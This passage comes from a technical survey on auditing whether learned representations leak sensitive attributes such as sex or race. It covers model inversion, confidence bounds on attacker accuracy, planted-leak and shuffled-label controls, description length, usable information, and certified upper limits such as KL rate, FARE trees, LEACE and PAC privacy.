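An attacker from the right family can still fail because its training settings don't suit the defended model. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (October 2026) measured how much this matters for *model inversion*, in which an attacker reconstructs recognisable faces of people from a classifier trained on their photographs. The standard attack adjusts the input to an image generator until the classifier identifies the generated face as a chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face looks like that person.

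Smith and colleagues kept the generator and the defended models unchanged. They replaced the attack's loss with cross-entropy or a variant of it, and multiplied the attack's initial learning rate by ten. The table gives the percentage of reconstructions of FaceScrub faces that the judging classifier assigned to the right person.

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
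| None | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| AT-AT | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Measured leakage rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. It rose most, from 10.5% to 69.2%, for NegLS, which suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows. For MID, which limits the mutual information between a model's input and its prediction, leakage was about one and a half times the standard attack's figure. The exception was AT-AT, a research tool that gains privacy by deliberately making the classifier easy to fool. Taking the highest of three results inflates the figures slightly, but not enough to explain the rise for NegLS.

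The results also depended on which classifier evaluated the reconstructions. For one model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while a classifier trained to withstand small changes to images recognised 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, the usual classifier recognised 82.3% and the second recognised 46.3%.

Reconstructing a face is a different task from predicting S from Z, so these factors can't be applied to the attacks on mutual information penalties. In both tasks, though, a failed optimisation produces the same low score as a safe model. Before recording that an attack failed, an auditor should vary the attacker's loss, learning rate and starting weights, and rescale Z. Rescaling alone exposed the leaks that Gupta and colleagues found.

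### From accuracy to a lower limit

Suppose the chosen attacker is right for 56% of 10,000 test cases, split evenly between two values of S. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had this result for race. The standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 10,000) = 0.0050

so the 95% interval runs from 55.0% to 57.0%. The lower bound on the information, 2(a − 1/2)², gives 0.0051 nats at an accuracy of 55.0%. The auditor can report that Z carries at least about 0.005 nats about S, with the usual 95% confidence. With only 1,000 test cases, the lower limit would be 52.9%, or 0.0017 nats.

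The upper end of the interval, 57.0%, applies only to this attacker's accuracy. Even if this attacker had been right 50% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 51%, a better attacker might still have reached 90%.

This calculation assumes that the auditor chose the attacker before looking at the test cases. If the auditor tested twenty attackers that had no information and made independent errors, the best would score about 50.9% on average. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate of 5% by the number of attackers. For twenty attackers, this lowers the lower limit from 55.0% to 54.5%, which corresponds to about 0.004 nats. Choosing the attacker on separate validation data, as He and colleagues do, makes this correction unnecessary.

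The interval is also too narrow if the test cases are not independent. Elazar and Goldberg took their gender and age data from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If 10,000 test tweets were spread evenly over 436 people, and the attacker's successes on one person's tweets had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 80% larger. Resampling people instead of single tweets gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

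An average doesn't show how unevenly information leaks. Elazar and Goldberg repeated their race experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker for each. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them (82%). In one system that Politis and Pappas reviewed, an attacker recovered 3.7% of words over three sessions combined but 5.7% in the worst session. An audit should report leakage for the most exposed group as well as the average, and correct for having searched for that group.

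### Planted leaks

A *positive control* is a known leak that the auditor adds on purpose. If the attacker fails to detect it, a low score on the real representation is not evidence that the representation doesn't leak.

An auditor can plant a leak of about 0.01 nats in a balanced dataset by copying S, flipping the copy at random for 43% of people and adding it to Z. An ideal attacker would then be right 57% of the time. The form of the leak matters as much as its size, because an attacker that detects an easy leak may miss a harder one. Even logistic regression will detect the copy if it is a separate component of ordinary scale. Scaling that component down to ±0.001 tests whether the attacker's training can cope with small features. Splitting the copy between two components whose xor recovers it tests whether the attacker can combine features.

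Politis and Pappas's earlier paper, *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026), uses a "dose ladder" of planted leaks, which vary in strength and in the number of records they affect, to find where each measurement begins to respond. The auditor sets the pass mark from these results before testing the defence.

The number of test cases limits how small an advantage an audit can detect. With 1,000 balanced test cases, a standard 5% significance test detects an attacker's advantage over chance four times out of five if the attacker's true accuracy is about 54.4%. Detecting an accuracy of 51% as reliably takes nearly 20,000 cases.

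A model trained without the penalty is a different control. According to *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a framework for testing the privacy of split language models, a defence can seem effective when the attack already fails without it. In this framework, a defence can pass only if the same attack has also been run on an undefended version. The framework also lists tests that were not run and saves the attackers' predictions so others can check the scores.

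An audit that detects every planted leak may still miss a real one. Training against a critic may leave leaks in a form that is unusually hard for similar networks to detect, and planted leaks have not been shaped by that training.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling S among the people in the study breaks any connection with Z. If an attacker trained and tested on shuffled labels still beats chance, the audit has an error, such as letting test labels influence the choice of attacker. Repeating the whole audit on many shuffles, including the choice of the strongest attacker, shows how high the best score can get by luck. If Z leaked nothing about S, the real score would beat the scores from all 99 of 99 shuffles at most 1% of the time.

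How the labels are shuffled determines which errors the control can expose. Suppose the data contain many recordings of each person, with the same people in the training and test groups. An attacker could learn to recognise individuals and memorise their sex. Giving every recording its own random label removes this shortcut, so the control stays at chance and doesn't reveal the overlap. If each person instead gets one random label for all their recordings, an attacker that recognises people will beat chance, which exposes the overlap.

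In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced controls of this second kind for studying language models. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then subtracted a classifier's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on real grammatical labels. They call the difference *selectivity*, and it helps researchers judge whether a representation makes grammar explicit or the classifier has largely learned the task itself.

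Selectivity is a poor guide for choosing an attacker, because an attacker benefits from any means of predicting S, including memorisation. On one task, simple linear classifiers had higher selectivity than networks of similar accuracy, so maximising selectivity could lead an auditor to pick the weaker attack. Selectivity can also mislead when used for its intended purpose. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the classifier that seemed most selective by other tests was right on 74% of the random labels, which made it look the least selective. The explanation offered is that representations contain the identity of each word, so a classifier's ability to learn random labels from them is not necessarily a flaw.

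Shuffling labels within groups tests more narrowly whether a classifier uses information beyond the variable that defines the groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a classifier can tell which internal states of a language model lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could score well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position keeps the relationship between position and label but removes everything else. All 50 classifiers at the main layers still beat this control, with an average lead in AUC of 28 points for one model and 26 for the other. In an audit of chest X-rays, the equivalent would be to shuffle the chest-tube labels among patients with the same diagnosis, so that any lead over the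 control comes from information beyond the diagnosis.

### Curves and description length

Training attackers of increasing size on increasing amounts of data shows whether accuracy has levelled off, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, someone with more resources would probably do better, and the reported figure is a clear underestimate.

A curve that stays flat at chance is harder to interpret, because overfitting can hide a weak leak. For vectors with 768 components, a leak of 0.01 nats would lower the loss of unregularised logistic regression on new data, but overfitting would raise that loss by more until the attacker had about 38,000 labelled people to train on. We would therefore expect a flat curve from 1,000 to 5,000 people with or without the leak. More data also doesn't help if the attacker uses a model family that can't detect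 the leak.

*Description length* combines the whole learning curve into one number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has both the representations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the representations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible:

1. Send the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples without using the representations, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
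2. Let both sides train the same classifier on everything sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to encode the next block, at −log₂ p bits for a label that the classifier gave probability p.
4. Repeat with blocks that end at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on up to 100%.

If a few examples are enough to learn the pattern, the later blocks take few bits to encode and the total length is short. The *compression* is the length without a classifier, n log₂ K for n labels from K classes, divided by this total.

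Voita and Titov tested the method on grammatical labels and on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. On the lowest layer of a language model, a classifier was right 93.7% of the time for the real labels and 96.3% for the random ones, so by accuracy alone the random labels look better encoded. But the description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Description length ranked the two correctly in all ten classifier settings tested, compared with two of the ten for accuracy.

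Description length shows how easily an attacker with few labelled examples could exploit a leak. The average saving per label cannot exceed the mutual information, so a clear saving is evidence of a leak. The method is much less suitable for detecting weak leaks, because the total includes the bits needed to learn the classifier's weights. In a balanced dataset of 10,000 people with a leak of 0.0098 nats, or 0.014 bits, the greatest possible saving is about 140 bits out of 10,000. Learning 100 weights adds (100/2) × log₂ 10,000, or about 660 bits, by a standard approximation. The code would therefore be longer than one that ignores Z, even though the same classifier, trained on all 10,000 people, should beat chance on new people.

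### When fair predictions hide a leak

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) used description length to test models whose predictions looked fair. The models predicted a person's occupation from a biography. The debiasing changed the training data and used no mutual information penalty, but the same test applies to any system judged by its predictions.

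As one measure of bias, Orgad and colleagues used the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the model's accuracy gap between women and men in that occupation. Training on a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. But the compression of gender labels fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, so gender was still nearly as easy to extract. When they kept the encoder and retrained only the final layer, which predicts occupations, the correlation rose back to 0.70, so the earlier improvement had come mostly from the final layer.

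Another method repeated examples from the smaller group until the two groups were equal in size. This raised the compression to 8.52, making gender easier to extract. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov report a similar effect for other kinds of bias.

Retraining the final layer would test the glaucoma detector and the reward models with little compute. If the bias returns, the encoder had kept the attribute. If it doesn't, the encoder may still have kept the attribute, because using it may not have improved the new layer's predictions.

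### Information that a limited attacker can use

Mutual information counts everything that an attacker with unlimited computing power could extract. An encrypted message, for example, can have high mutual information with its sender's plans, although nobody without the key can read them. Xu and colleagues define a quantity for attackers with stated limits. Let V be a family of classifiers that includes ones which ignore their input. The *usable information* is

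I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − min over f in V of E[−log f(S|Z)]

where H_V(S) is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach without seeing Z. If V contains every possible classifier, this is the ordinary mutual information. For the xor representation, it is zero when V is logistic regression and 1 bit when V includes a suitable small network. The zero is correct as a statement about logistic regression.

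Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so processing a representation can increase it. For example, decrypting a message about secret plans makes the plans readable without adding to the mutual information between the message and the plans. Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack similarly transformed censored representations to make a sensitive attribute easier to infer. An audit that reports usable information must therefore include in V, the set of allowed predictors, any processing that an attacker might do first.

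In return, samples can give an upper limit, which is impossible for mutual information without assumptions about the data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N samples is within

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N)

of the true value. R measures how flexible the family is, and B limits the size of the log-probabilities its members can output. With B = 1, 95% confidence and 10,000 samples, the second term alone is 0.054 nats, which would still allow an accuracy of up to 66%. Reducing it to 0.01 nats takes about 295,000 samples.

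The theorem also assumes that training finds the best member of the family. Logistic regression can come very close, but a neural network may stop at a poor solution and give an estimate that is too low. Above all, the limit covers only attackers in V, so it is far more suitable when the auditor knows what will use the features, such as a linear scoring layer, than for a public release, where anyone can choose the attack. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what Z adds for an attacker in V who already knows another variable, such as a diagnosis.

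### Five verdicts for an audit

Politis and Pappas's paper of November 2026 shows what happens when an audit's own instruments fail. They went back over the records of a single research programme on split language models and gave each privacy claim one of five verdicts:

- *Breach*: a properly tested attack exceeded the limit set in advance.
- *Non-detection*: a properly tested attack stayed within the limit, for this model, dataset and budget.
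- *Undetermined*: missing tests or failed controls prevent a pass.
- *Invalid*: an error means that the score does not measure what it was supposed to.
- *Out of scope*: the claim extends to an attacker or a system that the experiment did not cover.

One set of experiments compared 19 configurations and required 24 attacking classifiers, called probes. Each probe combined a target, a channel and a type of defence, and had to pass its controls before use, but only four did. These four tried to recover the bytes of the user's text from the gradients travelling in each direction, and they showed breaches in 13 of the 19 configurations. Privacy was undetermined for the other six, although each had already failed on accuracy or on whether the remote server was contributing anything. The 20 failed probes could not show that any configuration was private, but they did not weaken the evidence for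 the 13 breaches, because the probes that found those had passed their controls.

Reporting the result of each attack separately reveals leaks that an overall verdict can hide. In a later trial of seven configurations, probes for the share of punctuation in the text beat their controls by 0.79 to 0.89 on a correlation scale, where the limit was 0.02. Probes for the type of the next byte exceeded the same limit in all seven. But under the trial's rules, three of the seven configurations received an overall verdict of "undetermined" because some punctuation probes scored slightly outside the permitted range on shuffled labels.

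The test judged invalid was meant to measure whether an attacker could recover the current word from the model's internal state. A programming error had paired each state with the next word, so the scores measured how well the attacker could predict that word instead. The near-zero MINE estimates were classed as non-detections, and the claim that they certified a small leak was classed as out of scope.

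Politis and Pappas chose these cases after the results were known, and all of them come from related projects, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often audits fail elsewhere. The cases show that several kinds of failure can occur in one programme, and no single test exposes them all.

| Failure | Test that exposes it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging critic | Keep training the old critic on the frozen encoder | Leaks that the critic cannot represent, or misses because it is stuck at a poor optimum |
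| Weak critic | Train larger attackers and attackers from other families, and plot their accuracy against size and data | Leaks that every family tried has missed |
| Wrong layer | Attack each vector that anyone stores, shares or uses, and retrain the final layer | Outputs missing from the auditor's list |
| Missed channel | Record everything that the attacker receives, including gradients, and attack it all together | Facts that the attacker learns from elsewhere |
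| Broken probe | Plant leaks of several forms and sizes, shuffle the labels, and check that each label matches its vector | Real leaks in a form unlike any that the auditor planted |

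## Methods that give a real upper limit

A developer can set an upper limit on I(Z;S) by building the encoder so that its output cannot carry much information, for example by adding a known amount of noise or allowing only a few possible outputs. This limit follows from the encoder's known form, so it holds however badly any critic was trained. A failed attack or a low estimate from a critic gives no such limit. Most of these restrictions on the encoder also remove information that the task needs.

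### A limit from known noise

Suppose the encoder computes a vector from each photograph x and adds Gaussian noise of known size, so that p(z|x) has a formula. The developer also chooses a fixed reference distribution r(z), such as a standard Gaussian. Then

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ E_X[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ]

The first step is the data processing inequality, since the encoder computes Z from X alone. The second follows from the identity

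E_X[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(Z;X) + KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

because the last divergence is never negative. Song and colleagues prove the same result for an encoder that also receives S. The average divergence from r, often called the *KL rate*, involves no critic. A poor choice of r loosens the limit but never invalidates it.

For example, let Z have 10 components, each the sum of a signal and independent noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the squared signal averages 0.01 in each component, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01. With a standard Gaussian as r, the divergence for each component is half the squared signal, or 0.005 nats on average, so I(Z;S) is at most 0.05 nats. Giving r a variance of 1.01 lowers the limit slightly, to (10/2) × ln 1.01 = 0.0498 nats. This lower limit is the *capacity* of the channel, the most information that any signal of this strength can carry through this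 noise. An attacker could guess sex correctly at most 65.8% of the time in a balanced set of faces.

If the encoder clips every signal to between −0.1 and 0.1, the limit of 0.05 nats holds for any population, including one unlike the training data. The earlier proof that no finite sample can give a general upper limit doesn't apply, because this limit doesn't depend on a sample. Without clipping, the developer has to estimate the signal's strength from data. As with variational autoencoders, the noise must stay in the released vector, and repeated encodings of one photograph weaken the protection. With 100 encodings, the limit would rise to 3.5 nats, far more than the 0.693 nats that sex can carry.

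The same limit applies to everything else in the photograph, including the task label. By Fano's inequality, predicting a balanced yes-or-no label with 90% accuracy requires at least 0.368 nats of information. But a total limit of 0.368 nats would also allow an attacker to guess the person's sex with 90% accuracy. The KL rate alone therefore cannot show that an encoder kept the task label and discarded the sensitive attribute.

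Song and colleagues recommend the KL rate for developers who value a true guarantee over informative representations. But in one of their experiments on census records, they allowed a rate of up to 10 nats and relied on an adversary to keep the information about gender below 0.1 nats. The 10-nat limit did not restrict the information about gender, which can be at most 0.693 nats.

### Why a deterministic encoder has no such limit

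Without noise, p(z|x) puts all its probability on a single point, and its divergence from any continuous r is infinite. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2023) explains that I(Z;X) is also uninformative for a network that never maps two inputs to the same vector. This mutual information is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and it doesn't depend on the network's weights if they are discrete.

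They also state that I(Z;S) is infinite for such networks, but that can't be true when S is a two-valued attribute, because I(Z;S) never exceeds H(S). A deterministic encoder may even carry no information about S, but its form doesn't prove this. The finite precision of computers doesn't give a useful limit either, since ten 32-bit numbers can hold up to 320 bits.

### Subtracting the information worth keeping

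A tighter limit comes from subtracting the information in Z that has nothing to do with S. When the encoder sees only X,

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

where the last term is the information that Z provides about the photograph to someone who already knows S. Moyer and colleagues expand it as H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). They train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and S, and use its average negative log-probability in place of H(X|Z,S):

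I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + E[ −log p(x|z,s) ]

A poor decoder makes the right-hand side larger, so the upper bound is looser but still valid. The decoder receives S separately, so including S in Z does not improve reconstruction, while the first term penalises it.

They tested the method in 2018 on the Adult dataset of census records. A new attacker identified people's sex 88.8% of the time after an earlier adversarial method and 77.6% of the time after theirs. Always guessing the majority sex would be right 67.5% of the time. Their method also had slightly higher accuracy on the main task, at 84.2% compared with 83.1%. It removed about half of the attacker's remaining advantage over majority guessing, but by Fano's inequality at least 0.099 nats of information about sex remained. Song and Shmatikov later found that the method hid race no better than adversarial training did.

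The value of Moyer and colleagues' training loss can't be converted into an upper limit in nats, because the loss omits H(X|S), which doesn't depend on the encoder but is unknown. The loss also approximates I(Z;X) using the divergences between pairs of examples in a batch.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the unknown entropy. They bound I(Z;X) from above by the KL rate and I(Z;X|S) from below with a contrastive critic, which gives

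I(Z;S) ≤ KL rate − Î(Z;X|S)

Because this formula subtracts the critic's estimate, a weak critic loosens the upper limit but, sampling error aside, does not invalidate it. The limit may still be too loose to be useful. With 128 examples, for instance, the contrastive estimate cannot exceed 4.85 nats, so a KL rate of 10 nats would give a limit of at least 5.15 nats. To certify a leak of 0.01 nats or less, the combined looseness of the two bounds could be at most 0.01 nats.

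The method still worked well in their experiments, where they weighted the two terms differently during training. They scored each method on the range of trade-offs it offered between accuracy and equal treatment of the groups, with a maximum score of 1. On the Adult data, their method scored 0.307, Song and colleagues' method 0.251, Moyer and colleagues' 0.182, and Roy and Boddeti's adversarial method 0.144.

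### Encoders with finitely many outputs

An encoder with K possible outputs can carry at most ln K nats. This limit alone is useless for a two-valued attribute, because even two outputs allow 0.693 nats, which is enough to reveal the attribute completely. But if K is small, a developer can count how many women and men receive each output. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't cover this case, because it relied on an encoder with far more possible outputs than there were people in the sample.

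Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, use a decision tree as the encoder. The tree sorts people into k groups, or cells, and gives everyone in a cell the same vector. The best possible attacker guesses, for each cell, the sex that is more likely to land there. If the attacker's accuracy, averaged equally over women and men, is a, no yes-or-no decision based on the cells can have a gap between the sexes of more than 2a − 1. The procedure finds an upper limit on a:

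1. Train the tree, favouring splits that predict the task label but leave the sexes mixed.
2. On people who played no part in training, count the women and men in each cell and compute an upper confidence limit on the attacker's accuracy there.
3. On a third set of people, average these limits according to how many people fall into each cell, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Double the result and subtract one.

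The limit holds with 95% confidence for every classifier that anyone might train on the cells, with any amount of computing power. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but the people in the samples must be drawn independently from the population where the system will operate. The limit doesn't cover an attacker who has other information about those people.

In one example, with patients' age as the sensitive attribute, a standard classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% and a gap of 26.2 points, and the certified limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on the same cells, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every classifier's gap stayed below the limit. If the gap is at most 39.1 points, an attacker can predict a balanced attribute with at most 69.6% accuracy. The information about such an attribute is at most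 ln 2 times the gap, or 0.27 nats here.

The most accurate trees came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of an unrestricted model. Trees with small gaps lost more accuracy. On US census data, a tree with six cells had a measured gap of only 0.5 points, but its accuracy was 75.1%, and Jovanović and colleagues describe it as sacrificing a great deal of accuracy for fairness. Certifying a very small gap also requires data on many people. If a cell contains 500 women and 500 men, the 95% interval for the share of women runs from about 47% to 53%. With cells of that size, the certified gap cannot be much below 6 points, even if the sexes are perfectly mixed.

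Cerrato and colleagues instead restrict a neural network so that each unit in one layer outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the input. They add up the information each unit carries about S and use the total as an upper limit for the whole layer. This limit fails for the xor representation, where the total is zero although the two units together reveal S completely. The proof requires a quantity to be nonnegative, but in this case it equals −1 bit. A valid limit would have to count combinations of outputs, as a second version of their method does. Ten units already have 1,024 combinations, so a certificate like the one for decision trees would need a large sample.

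### Linear erasure

LEACE guarantees protection only against linear attackers. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average vector. The "if" direction follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average score over the women in the data equals its score for the women's average vector, and a convex loss such as cross-entropy is on average at least as high as the loss at that average score. If women and men have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so guessing that score for everyone does at least as well as the linear predictor.

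LEACE rescales Z so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the direction in which the group averages differ, and then reverses the rescaling. For a two-valued attribute, it removes at most one direction. No linear transformation gives the same guarantee with a smaller average squared change to Z.

LEACE can remove information with little loss of accuracy on the main task. On vectors computed from people's biographies, it reduced logistic regression to chance at identifying gender, while accuracy on occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their occupation fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. Retraining the occupation classifier on the altered vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also widened the gap to 15.8 points.

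LEACE's guarantee does not limit mutual information. The two groups in the xor representation already have the same average vector, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged, and all 0.693 nats would remain. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Its method, PEF, maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no attacker can tell the groups apart. *LEACE* conjectures that, in general, nobody can hide an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. One reason is that a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and removing it would be as hard as finding it.

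Even after LEACE, the group averages will differ slightly for people outside the fitting data. He et al. show that the squared difference grows with the number of components and shrinks with the number of people in the fitting data. Eid et al. point out that if the encoder keeps training afterwards, it can move the attribute into directions that the fixed transformation doesn't remove, so they refit LEACE every five passes through the data.

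### Noise calibrated to a budget

The noisy encoder described earlier has its noise built in, but *PAC Privacy* (2022) introduced a way to work out how much noise to add to an existing process. A developer runs the process on many randomly drawn versions of the secret data, measures how much the output varies, and adds enough noise to keep the mutual information within a chosen budget. If the output is a single number with variance v and the Gaussian noise has variance σ², the mutual information is at most ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), the same formula as for the channel. For an ordinary face encoder with 10 components, noise with 100 times each component's variance would give the same limit of 0.0498 nats.

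In *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025), the budget is an upper limit on how much information the noised output contains about the data. If those data are the photographs, the data processing inequality extends the limit to sex and to any other attribute that reaches the output only through them. The limit covers every attacker who sees only the noised output. It is guaranteed only if the secret data come from the distribution used in the simulation and the simulation has measured the variance accurately.

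*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) describes a way to protect the text used to fine-tune a language model. The method forms 128 overlapping subsets of the text, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tunes one version of the model on each subset. One version is chosen at random as the real one, and the secret is which version that is, rather than a person's attribute. For each token of output, all the versions vote, and the system adds noise to the real version's vote according to how much they disagree. If they all agree, the vote reveals nothing about which is real and needs no noise.

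With a budget of b nats per token, T tokens reveal at most bT nats about the secret. At b = 2⁻³², a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 nats, so an attacker can correctly guess whether a record was in the real subset at most 51.08% of the time. The direct estimate of the leakage was about 17% of the budget. The system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The guarantee covers attackers who choose their own prompts but see only the model's output, not its weights. It limits only what they can infer about which training subset was used. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some versions memorise a planted passage, the system produced the passage about equally often whether or not the real version had memorised it. The guarantee does not limit what a summary reveals about a patient's race, for example, so a developer who wants to hide such an attribute must define the secret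 to include it.

### What full removal costs

Even a perfect method must reduce accuracy when the attribute and the task label are correlated. Suppose that Z contains no information about S. Any yes-or-no prediction from Z must then have the same rate of positive answers, t, in both groups. If the true rates are π₁ and π₀, the error rates in the two groups are at least |t − π₁| and |t − π₀|, so

error in group 1 + error in group 0 ≥ |π₁ − π₀|

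In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If a classifier predicts a collapsed lung equally often in both groups, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 77 percentage points. If it were always right about patients without a tube, it would be wrong about at least 77% of those with one. Only about 7% of the images show a tube, so the overall error rate could still be as low as 5.7%, which would largely hide the harm to patients with tubes.

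Partial removal lowers the minimum error. If the rates of positive predictions can differ by up to g, the errors must add up to at least |π₁ − π₀| − g. In a balanced dataset, a leak of 0.01 nats allows a gap of at most 14 percentage points, so with the same two disease rates the errors would still add up to at least 63 points. If the attribute and the label are independent, this minimum is zero, but limiting the total information in Z can still reduce accuracy.

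Developers can lose less accuracy by changing what the method has to hide. A version of LEACE from He and colleagues equalises the average vectors only among patients with the same diagnosis. It doesn't hide what the diagnosis implies about the tube, but it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE. Gupta and colleagues similarly train their encoder to keep information about the label that S does not already provide. In their experiments, the gap between groups fell sharply with only a slight loss of accuracy.

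### Where an estimator penalty still helps

A critic-based penalty can be useful when a separate certification procedure provides the guarantee. Jovanović and colleagues' procedure can be applied to any encoder with a small, finite set of outputs, however it was trained. A developer could train a neural encoder with a vCLUB penalty, sort its outputs into 50 cells and certify those cells on data from new people. If the penalty had worked badly, the certified gap would be large but still valid. The penalty could also improve the result, because Jovanović and colleagues expect cells formed without regard to fairness to trade off fairness and accuracy poorly.

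The penalty can also be combined with noise. The noise limits the total information in Z, while the penalty encourages the encoder to use that information for the task instead of for S. Esser and colleagues combined the two in their image system, where the noise compensated for a critic that the encoder had learned to fool.

A penalty alone is also reasonable if the developer controls how the representation will be used and can test that use directly, as with a reward model's scores. Song and colleagues likewise recommend their adversarial estimate for developers who want more informative representations and can accept a guarantee that holds only with an optimal adversary. If the data will be released to people who can choose their own attack, the developer needs a limit that doesn't depend on the critic.
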